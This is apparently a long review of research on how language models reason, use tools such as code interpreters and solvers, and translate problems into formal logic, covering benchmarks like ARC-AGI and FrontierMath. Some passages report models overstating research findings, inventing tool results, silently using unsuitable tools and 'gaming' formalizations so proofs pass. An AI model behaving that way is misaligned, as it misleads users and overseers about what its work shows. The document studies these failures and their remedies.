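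In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols. "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than", so the line x = 7 + 2 would set x to 5, and a loop with the condition 2 < 5 would never start. In another condition, the usual operations had symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few models will have seen often. Both conditions require the model to look up the rules, but only the first also requires it to ignore the symbols' old meanings, so comparing them separates the two difficulties.

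The researchers first checked that models could read the notation. Most models almost always chose the correct plain-language description of a rule from five options, or the correct rule for a description from five options. The table shows results for one of the two ways the researchers wrote the rules.

| Programs and model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short, written by people** | | | |
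| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| **Long, generated at random** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B | 15% | 0% | 1% |

On the short programs, most models lost much more accuracy with swapped meanings than with new symbols. The old meanings were therefore a bigger obstacle than the unfamiliar notation, as misleading words were for some models in the disguised planning domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected, so not all language models have this problem. The random programs were much longer, with a median of 794 lines compared with 19, and on these even Gemini lost 30 points with swapped meanings. It also lost 22 points with new symbols, so much of the difficulty came from following any unusual rules through a complicated program.

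Scores depended heavily on the notation used to write the rules. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 7% in the notation used for the table, which breaks execution into very small steps, but 71% in a coarser notation. o3-mini did better in the fine notation, scoring 63% compared with 41% in the coarse one. A low score in one notation therefore doesn't show that a model can't set aside what it learned.

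In a stricter test, models had to write out every step of the execution, including the rule applied and the resulting values. Gemini scored highest, at 35%. It was no less accurate with swapped meanings than with the usual ones, so its score reflects the difficulty of producing a long, exact record rather than a conflict with training.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the scores may not reflect current models. The test also excludes tools. With a code interpreter, a model would only have to translate the altered rules into a program instead of applying them hundreds of times itself.

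### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet to measure how well a system can learn something new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one helps little with the others.

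*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers tested each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle on between two and ten members of the public, at least two of whom solved it. This shows that the puzzles need no special training, but not that a typical person would solve all of them.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Commercial models, which don't face the competition's limits, scored slightly higher, and ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026.

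ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must find out what each action does and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another has mechanisms the player can rotate, extend and shorten. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by late July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% in September.

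Part of this rise came from the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second set-up uses the provider's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table compares the standard set-up with the best result that ARC Prize or Faisal reports for each model.

| Model | Standard set-up | Best reported result |
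|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the provider's features on and reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that widely shared comparisons set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard set-up. The like-for-like rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found the same effect in GPT-5.6. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

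Which set-up is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing models from different companies, and argues that a future general AI should succeed under those conditions. But human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the provider's set-up seems closer to the human test. The gap matters to someone who wants to rely on a model because a score measures the model and its surrounding software together.

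The games also measure how efficiently a player learns. ARC Prize tested about 500 people and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. With the provider's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average, so it wasn't winning by trying moves at random. But the count doesn't include thinking, and a model can consider many possible moves before it makes one.

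Astra seems to have kept track of the games by writing notes in a compact notation it invented for positions, rules and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote programs for the maze game that found routes, predicted the patrols and checked the predictions against what happened. Both methods record the current state outside the model's internal working, which also helped in the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment.

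Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train models on similar games and puzzles, so the games may not have been entirely unfamiliar. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, higher than the best competition entry of 2025. Such a small model can have little general knowledge, so practice on puzzles of this type probably accounts for much of its success.

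The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses an openly available model and no internet access. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, again on the public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs that transform one grid into another, and another agent revises the results. Testing against the example pairs rules out any program that fails to reproduce them, but a program that passes may still have the wrong rule, because different rules can agree on a few examples. For the games, the agents try short sequences of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

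ARC Prize doesn't regard these results as proof of general intelligence. The games always respond the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems outside a test. Faisal reports that the organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and that it will require new ideas.

### Research-level problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians write problems for it, each with a definite answer that a program can check. When the hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a revised version, including the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

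These problems are hard and largely unpublished, but the people who wrote them know the answers. Two tests from 2026 come closer to ordinary research, where someone must also decide which ideas are worth trying.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so their higher scores may reflect greater ability, that knowledge, or both. A test based on a new discovery can become contaminated within months, once models learn about the discovery in training.

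Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. R&D World describes six-day runs with budgets of $3,000, apparently from the same study. The agents could review the literature, write code, run experiments and produce papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. Two questions are too few for a reliable failure rate, and newer models have since appeared, but in this study the agents were much better at carrying out a research plan than at judging whether it was worth carrying out.

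### Why success and failure can both be real

A model can solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest tier and still fail at research, because the two kinds of task also differ in how answers can be checked. A FrontierMath problem has one correct answer, and a model can often test its ideas on small cases. For the questions Kirgis and colleagues used, no program could be used to identify a good result, so human experts had to judge it.

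Repeated attempts also help much less without a reliable way to check the results. A model that has one good idea among many may well choose a bad one and write a convincing paper about it.

Epoch AI's test shows that a measurable goal isn't enough. The models could run experiments to see whether a training method worked, but each experiment required money and computing time. A system solving ARC-AGI puzzles can test a program against the example grids almost for free, so it can try many more ideas that fail. When each test is expensive, success depends more on choosing the right idea early.

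Tool access explains less of the difference between the two research tests, because the agents in both could write and run code. It matters more when comparing the programming-rule tests, where models had to follow every step themselves, with ARC-AGI systems that could run and correct their own programs.

Models probably also do better on problems that resemble their training, although outsiders can't measure the resemblance when the training data is secret. Mathematics problems with definite answers resemble the problems developers use for reinforcement learning, even when the question is new. There are fewer examples with a clear reward for inventing a training method or choosing a research hypothesis. The small models trained by Sun and colleagues did best on harder versions of practised problems and worst when they needed a new strategy, which fits this explanation. But none of these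 tests separately varied the effort of checking, the number of attempts and the closeness to training, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

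## Experiments with and without tools

The most direct way to measure what a tool adds is to give a model the same problems with and without it. Guo and colleagues did this with an exact solver and attributed the remaining failures to interface errors. Other experiments have found larger gains, but also failures that occur when the tool correctly carries out the model's request, because the model ignores the result or relies on it too heavily.

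### Finding the next clause in a circuit

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), a model has to reconstruct a hidden logic circuit one clause at a time. Each clause has a switch and a few input bits, and outputs 1 only when the switch is on and all the input bits are 1. The circuit combines its clauses by XOR, so it outputs 1 only when an odd number of clauses output 1. At each step, the model receives the clauses found so far and examples in which the next clause's switch is always on and all later switches are off. It must name the next clause's input bits.

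A tiny version has four inputs and two inputs per clause. Suppose the model already knows that clause 1 uses inputs 1 and 2.

| Example | Switch of clause 1 | Inputs 1 to 4 | Output | Clause 1 gives | Clause 2 must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Off | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | On | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In example A, clause 1 gives 1 but the output is 0, so clause 2 must also give 1. This means both of clause 2's inputs are among 1, 2 and 4. Example B limits them to 2, 3 and 4, so they must be 2 and 4. Example C is consistent with this, because input 4 is 0. Someone who didn't know clause 1 might conclude from example A's output of 0 that clause 2 gives 0.

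The real test has 12 inputs, three inputs per clause and 32 examples. There are 220 possible clauses, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time. The clauses are random, so the earlier ones don't help predict the next, and the model is very unlikely to have seen the circuit in training. Depth is the number of clauses already known. The table shows how often two frontier models, both at high reasoning effort, identified the next clause correctly.

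| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, unaided | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, unaided | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Counting those as failures lowers its score to 88%, which is still far above 1%.

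Without tools, scores could collapse with depth even if the error rate per evaluation stayed constant. About half the known clauses are on in each example, so a solver that works through all 32 examples evaluates roughly 240 clauses at depth 15, 2,000 at depth 127 and 4,100 at depth 255. With an error rate of 0.2% per evaluation, its chance of making no mistakes would be about 62%, 2% and 0.03% at those depths. Opus 4.8's scores are close to these figures. A single error can be enough to cause failure, because a solver that wrongly decides the next clause gives 1 in one example rules out at least one of that clause's real inputs.

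The benefit of code might have come from running it, or from planning the calculation as a program. To separate these, Koplow and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, just after they had solved a step at depth 31 with a program. The researchers left the program and its output visible, told the models they could no longer run code, and gave them the next step. Although the program gave them a correct method, the models couldn't carry it out by hand. Neither got more than 0.4% right, even after three chances to revise, which is no better than guessing.

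Running code also helps models find their mistakes. At depth 127, one run was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and repairing its program. Even with the extra rounds, total token use at depth 31 rose by at most about 35%, and for the larger models it often fell because the code replaced long written calculations.

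Each test supplies the correct earlier clauses, so these scores don't show how often a model would reconstruct a whole circuit. A model that got each step right 98% of the time would get 255 steps in a row right less than 1% of the time, although a program could catch most wrong clauses by testing them against the examples. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026), a shorter account of an earlier version of the experiment, also notes that the task is narrow by design and doesn't establish how often the same collapse occurs in ordinary language. Once a model finds the method, which is to cancel the known clauses, the rest takes only a few lines of code. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that tools help with long, exact calculations, but weaker evidence that they help a model find a method.

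### Apple's puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave tools to models working on the four puzzles from Shojaee and colleagues. They compared DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 with their reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, with five attempts at each puzzle size.

The models had three kinds of help. In the first, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it. In the second, the model wrote something like a program but had to work out the result itself. The third was a scratchpad, which let the model spread its answer over up to five calls and pass notes from one call to the next. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results at one size of each puzzle.

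| Puzzle | Unaided | Code worked through by the model | Scratchpad | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 disks | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocks World, 9 blocks | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 per side | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

As in the circuit experiment, writing code helped much less when the model also had to execute it. With the interpreter, all four models solved the Tower of Hanoi every time with up to 13 disks, so reasoning models and ordinary ones no longer differed on this puzzle. In Blocks World, both reasoning models wrote programs that always worked, while DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in one of five attempts and Qwen 3 in two. So reasoning helped in writing the program, even though the interpreter did the long calculation.

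No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers per side by any method. Yet the puzzle is easy for a program. With three checkers per side, it has only 140 possible arrangements, and a standard search can check them all almost instantly. The failures must have come from the programs the models wrote or from the way the experiment handled their answers. Song and colleagues instead conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools.

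Some of the other results are doubtful. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing in four out of five attempts at every size, including 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's original boat sizes, which make puzzles with six or more pairs unsolvable. Either the boats were larger or the checker accepted invalid answers. The samples are also small. A model that fails all five attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 45%. The perfect scores on the Tower of Hanoi are more convincing, since a textbook program solves that puzzle at any size.

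### When a solver helps

Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is easy because the rules are short and explicit. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) examines which other problems suit this approach. It compares GPT-4o reasoning in words with GPT-4o writing code for a solver in Python or Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules.

The tests included Zebra puzzles, where clues such as "the teacher lives next to the tea drinker" determine who lives in which house. With *h* houses and *f* features, such as job and drink, the search space has (*h*!)*ᶠ* possible arrangements. *ZebraLogic* (2025) gives 1,296 for three houses and four features, and 13,824 for four houses and three features. With six of each, there are about 140 quadrillion.

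| Problems | In words | Python, no example in the prompt | Python, one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with a missing input | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| School mathematics with large numbers | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| Easy Zebra puzzles | 77.9% | 69.7% | 96.4% |
| Hard Zebra puzzles | 8.9% | 26.5% | 62.1% |

On ordinary school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 94.6% when reasoning in words and 87.7% when using Python without an example. The gap was much wider on identifying which everyday scientific facts support a conclusion, where it scored 81.8% in words and 27.4% with Prolog.

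He and Wang conclude that a solver helps only when a problem requires little implicit reasoning and has a large search space. Implicit reasoning uses facts or meanings that the text leaves out. For example, a problem about saving a fixed amount every month for a year depends on the unstated fact that a year has 12 months. Readers fill this in without noticing, but a solver can use it only if the model writes it down. The worked example in the prompt copied each sentence of a puzzle into the program as a comment, with its translation underneath. This format helped most on puzzles made up of explicit clues.

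Python also helped with large numbers, where there is little or no search space, so the word "only" is too strong. The benefit also depends on the model. CodeLlama-13B, a small model trained for programming, scored 22.1% on ordinary school mathematics when it reasoned in words and 38.9% when it used Python. A calculation that is easy for GPT-4o may be hard enough for a weaker model that translating it into code is worthwhile.

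The comparison on Zebra puzzles also favoured the solver. Models writing code had up to ten attempts to fix syntax errors, and the highest scores came when they were given a worked example. He and Wang didn't test any reasoning models, which do better unaided. However, *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) included reasoning models and found that unaided accuracy was mostly above 90% on small Zebra puzzles but fell sharply on larger ones. Most calls were limited to 4,096 output tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

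A solver can also fail when the search space is large. In He and Wang's tests, GPT-4o with Prolog solved 70% of puzzles with four houses and five features, but none with four houses and six features. Translation errors would probably have caused a more gradual decline, so the search probably ran out of time or memory. With Python, accuracy was 65% on puzzles with four houses and six features, and 12.5% on those with six of each. For problems of this size, the choice of solver and how the program is written matter as much as the decision to use a tool.

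### Correcting one step of a longer calculation

In the circuit and puzzle experiments, the interpreter did all the mechanical work. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested much more limited help. Four reasoning models predicted the output of 427 Python programs without running them. Their accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input.

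The most common failures were computation errors, such as wrong arithmetic or miscounting. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 96 elements in a list of 50 *a*'s and 50 *b*'s. For a sample of these failures, the researchers found the step the model got wrong, then wrote and ran a line of Python to compute it. They gave the model the correct part of its own reasoning and the verified value, and asked it to finish.

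| Model | Errors before | Errors after | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 155 | 57 | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 131 | 56 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 36 | 44% |
| o4-mini | 71 | 32 | 45% |
| All four models | 439 | 181 | 41% |

In the remaining errors, some models failed to use the correct value in their reasoning, and others later misread a loop or a condition. Sometimes a model made a new mistake after receiving the correct value.

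The researchers decided when these models used a tool and what to ask it, so the remaining errors come from using the result and from the rest of the calculation, which the models still did themselves. Abdollahi and colleagues' 58% success rate may also overstate the tool's value, because the experiment didn't compare using the tool with simply asking for a second attempt. In practice, there would be no reason to correct a single step, because an interpreter given the whole program would have returned the right output.

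### Inventing a tool, or failing to use one

The first stage of delegation, deciding whether to call a tool, includes recognising when no suitable tool is available. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that each required one of 296 tools, but withheld that tool. In one version of the test, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was always for the model to admit that it couldn't do the task. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

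| Model | Failure rate with no tools | Failure rate with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before further training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason about tool use made it better at tasks where the right tool was available, but much worse at noticing when it wasn't. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than three points, so a general decline in that ability doesn't explain the problem. Practice with tools doesn't fully explain it either, because both failure rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the same model only on school mathematics.

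Yin and colleagues argue that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. Their comparison doesn't completely isolate it, because the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better (an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.28). Part of the difference may therefore come from more successful training. The models were small, and Qwen3-32B rarely invented a tool when it had none. The large increase points to a risk of one kind of training and isn't an estimate for frontier models.

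Evidence on current models is less systematic. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes 25 cases of problematic behaviour, including one where a model made up its results without calling any tools. In another case, where the necessary tool was unavailable, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used an unsuitable one without saying so, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Claude models declined to substitute another tool. This suggests that newer and larger models may be better at avoiding unsuitable substitutes, but individual cases can't show how often a model skips a tool it needs.

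### Ignoring correct results and accepting wrong ones

A model may call the right tool, receive the right answer, and still give its own wrong one. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The squared distance is *x*² + (*x*²/2 − 9)², which is smallest when *x*² = 16 and then equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

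Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use a Python interpreter. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and in over half of those conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning. The researchers then looked at four models on four sets of mathematics problems. For every model on every set, in at least 15% of the errors, the tool's result was correct and the model ignored it.

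Always trusting the tool would lead models to adopt its mistakes. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models on questions they had answered correctly without a tool, replacing the tool's results with wrong ones. On average, the models adopted the wrong result 56.4% of the time when it came from a search engine and 33.5% when it came from a code interpreter. They sometimes accepted nonsensical results, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

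A working interpreter won't corrupt its results in this way, but its answer will still be wrong if the model's program misstates the problem. A model needs to question wrong results without throwing away good ones. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that a wrong final answer doesn't show how the model failed. The model may have accepted the first result without checking it, checked it against more bad evidence, or found the correct value and still chosen the wrong one.

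Some models don't even read the tool's result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes tests with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. When three GPT models had to retrieve the simulator's report themselves, they often left it unopened and answered from a separate output file they had designed, cutting digits off the value. The researchers reran the simulations from the models' logged inputs and found that the models had computed the correct value about as often as before, so they lost accuracy after the calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely answered this way, so giving a model a simulator doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

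*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examines how six models use image-analysis tools across five benchmarks. The models often called a tool without using what it returned, and most of the gain in accuracy came from the minority of runs in which they used the tools well. An average improvement can therefore hide many calls that contributed nothing.

### Correct answers with weaker arguments

Even when a model uses the tool's result and gives the right answer, the tool may have made the model's argument worse. For example, the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards is false, because when *n* is 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But a program that tests only the first 40 values finds a prime each time, which might look convincing.

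*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) uses "tool-induced myopia" for cases where a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model might check examples instead of proving a general claim, or find a minimum by numerical search without showing that nothing smaller exists. Using code for a difficult calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the necessary argument.

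The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. They compared the quality of reasoning only on problems answered correctly. For each problem, GPT-5 read one solution written with a code interpreter and one written without, and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted the steps of a reference solution that were missing. A small model trained to grade mathematical working scored the individual steps.

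| Model | Correct answers, without and with code | GPT-5 preferred the solution without code | Reference steps missing, without and with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0%, 28.7% | 58.6% | 45.7%, 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6%, 27.0% | 54.4% | 48.1%, 49.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1%, 64.4% | 49.0% | 45.5%, 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5%, 71.9% | 56.0% | 38.8%, 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3%, 25.1% | 52.7% | 54.2%, 56.6% |
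| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4%, 45.7% | 54.6% | 40.2%, 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0%, 40.5% | 41.3% | 50.9%, 52.8% |
| Average | 37.8%, 43.3% | 52.4% | 46.2%, 48.8% |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points, while all three measures of reasoning got somewhat worse. The average score for individual steps fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. These differences are smaller than the paper's abstract might suggest. Its claim that solutions without tools won "up to 41.5% more often" is based on the ratio of 58.6% to 41.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, not a gap of 41.5 percentage points.

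Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini were exceptions to this pattern. GPT-5 preferred Claude's solutions with code and had almost no preference between o4-mini's solutions with and without it. These two models' accuracy also improved most, so the largest gains didn't come with the clearest loss of quality. But the measures conflict for Claude, because its score for individual steps fell from 77.9% to 57.8% with code, the largest drop of any model.

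The kinds of error changed too. With code, models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but in nearly all cases GPT-5 found more faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. The preference for solutions without code also tended to grow with the number of tool calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ruled out the complexity of the code as an explanation. But harder problems probably lead to more calls, and they might also be where a model is most likely to replace a proof with a search.

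Much of this evidence depends on GPT-5's judgments, and GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. It could compare only the written solutions, which for some models leave out most of the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that counting missing steps also penalises valid solutions that take a different approach from the reference. The step grader is no more reliable as a measure of overall quality. It gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and GPT-5 only 57.5% when neither model used tools.

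The researchers also read some solutions themselves. From the correct solutions that used code and that both GPT-5 and the step grader had marked down, they chose the ten from each model with the most missing steps. They found myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). This shows that myopia occurs in a variety of models, but not how common it is overall, because the researchers chose the most suspicious cases.

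How much a weak argument behind a correct answer matters depends on what the user needs. A numerical search may be enough if the problem asks for a number that someone can verify. A user who needs a proof, or wants to apply the result to cases the program didn't test, also needs a sound argument.

### Remedies at each stage of delegation

Most of these studies also tried to prevent the failures they found. Two used preference training, which adjusts a model's weights to make the better of two responses more likely.

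| Stage | Failure | Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call a tool | Inventing a missing tool | One-sentence instruction | Rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5% |
| Deciding to call a tool | Inventing a missing tool | Preference training | Rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34 |
| Stating the problem | Writing a faulty program | Worked example in the prompt | GPT-4o's accuracy on hard Zebra puzzles rose from 26.5% to 62.1% |
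| Using the result | Leaving the report unopened | Naming the output to use | Models stopped answering from other files |
| Using the result | Overruling a correct result | Advice based on confidence in the code | Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points |
| Using the result | Replacing an argument with a check | One-sentence instruction | GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1% |
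| Using the result | Replacing an argument with a check | Preference training | GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6% |

Instructions worked best when they gave the model specific information it lacked, such as which file contained the authoritative result. A general instruction not to use unavailable tools barely changed a habit the model had learned in training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing invented tool calls unavoidably makes a model less useful, but they tested only one instruction and one form of preference training, too few to show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

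Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested their remedies only on GPT-4.1. For the preference training, they paired solutions that used code to support an argument with versions that relied too heavily on the tool. Both solutions in a pair reached the same results, so the model had to learn from the difference in reasoning. GPT-5 preferred the new solutions, which suggests that the training worked to some extent. But accuracy rose by only about six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and the score for individual steps fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

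Xu and colleagues used the model's own token probabilities to decide whether it should trust a tool's result. Their method takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the model's most likely choice at each token of its program. If the mean is above a threshold, the system prompts the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. The method requires no further training and improved the average score of all eight open models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

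A high score means the model was confident while writing the program, which tends to go with sound reasoning beforehand. But even with a high score, the program may not describe the original problem.

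## Audits of translation into formal language

Formalization means translating a problem from ordinary language into a language that a solver or proof checker accepts. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the original meaning. Solvers and proof checkers can't detect unfaithful formalizations, so several research groups have audited models' translations. They found that almost all of a model's translations can be valid in form while many have the wrong meaning, although the newest models rarely make such mistakes on textbook mathematics.

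### A wrong translation that a solver accepts

Suppose that only members of a club may vote, that Ana is a member, and that Ben may vote. It follows that Ben is a member. It doesn't follow that Ana may vote, because the rule makes membership necessary for voting but not sufficient. A faithful translation of the rule is

∀*x* (MayVote(*x*) → Member(*x*))

or "for every *x*, if *x* may vote, then *x* is a member". A model might easily write it the wrong way round:

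∀*x* (Member(*x*) → MayVote(*x*))

A solver accepts both formulas. Using the second, it proves in valid steps that Ana may vote, and it can no longer prove that Ben is a member.

A syntax error, by contrast, breaks the rules of the formal language. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones, such as unmatched parentheses, a variable without a quantifier (∀ for "every" or ∃ for "some"), and a predicate that takes one argument in one place and two in another. A parser catches all of these but not errors of meaning, so researchers often judge a translation by whether the solver's final answer is correct. This measure is rough because a wrong translation can still lead to the right answer.

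The club example can illustrate the main errors of meaning.

| Error | What the solver receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | "Every member may vote" | It proves that Ana may vote |
| Wrong quantifier | The rule with ∃ in place of ∀ | It can't prove that Ben is a member |
| Dropped premise | No statement that Ben may vote | It can't prove that Ben is a member |
| Invented axiom | An extra rule that all members have equal voting rights | It proves that Ana may vote |
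| Conclusion as axiom | An extra statement that Ana may vote | It proves that Ana may vote |

A dropped premise is usually less dangerous than an added one. In standard logic, removing a premise never makes anything new provable, so at worst the solver fails to prove something true. An added premise can let the solver prove something false, and if it contradicts the other premises, the solver can prove anything.

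### Logic problems in Lean

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit this weakness. They define formalization gaming as a translation error that lets a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed, whether or not the model meant to cheat. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 worked on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to define their own predicates and axioms in Lean and decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain, with up to three attempts to produce code that compiled. The researchers ran every condition three times.

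In the single-pass conditions, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. It either chose its own answer or had to prove a specified one, once as true and once as false, with the option of reporting failure. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Depending on the model and condition, 87–99% of the outputs compiled.

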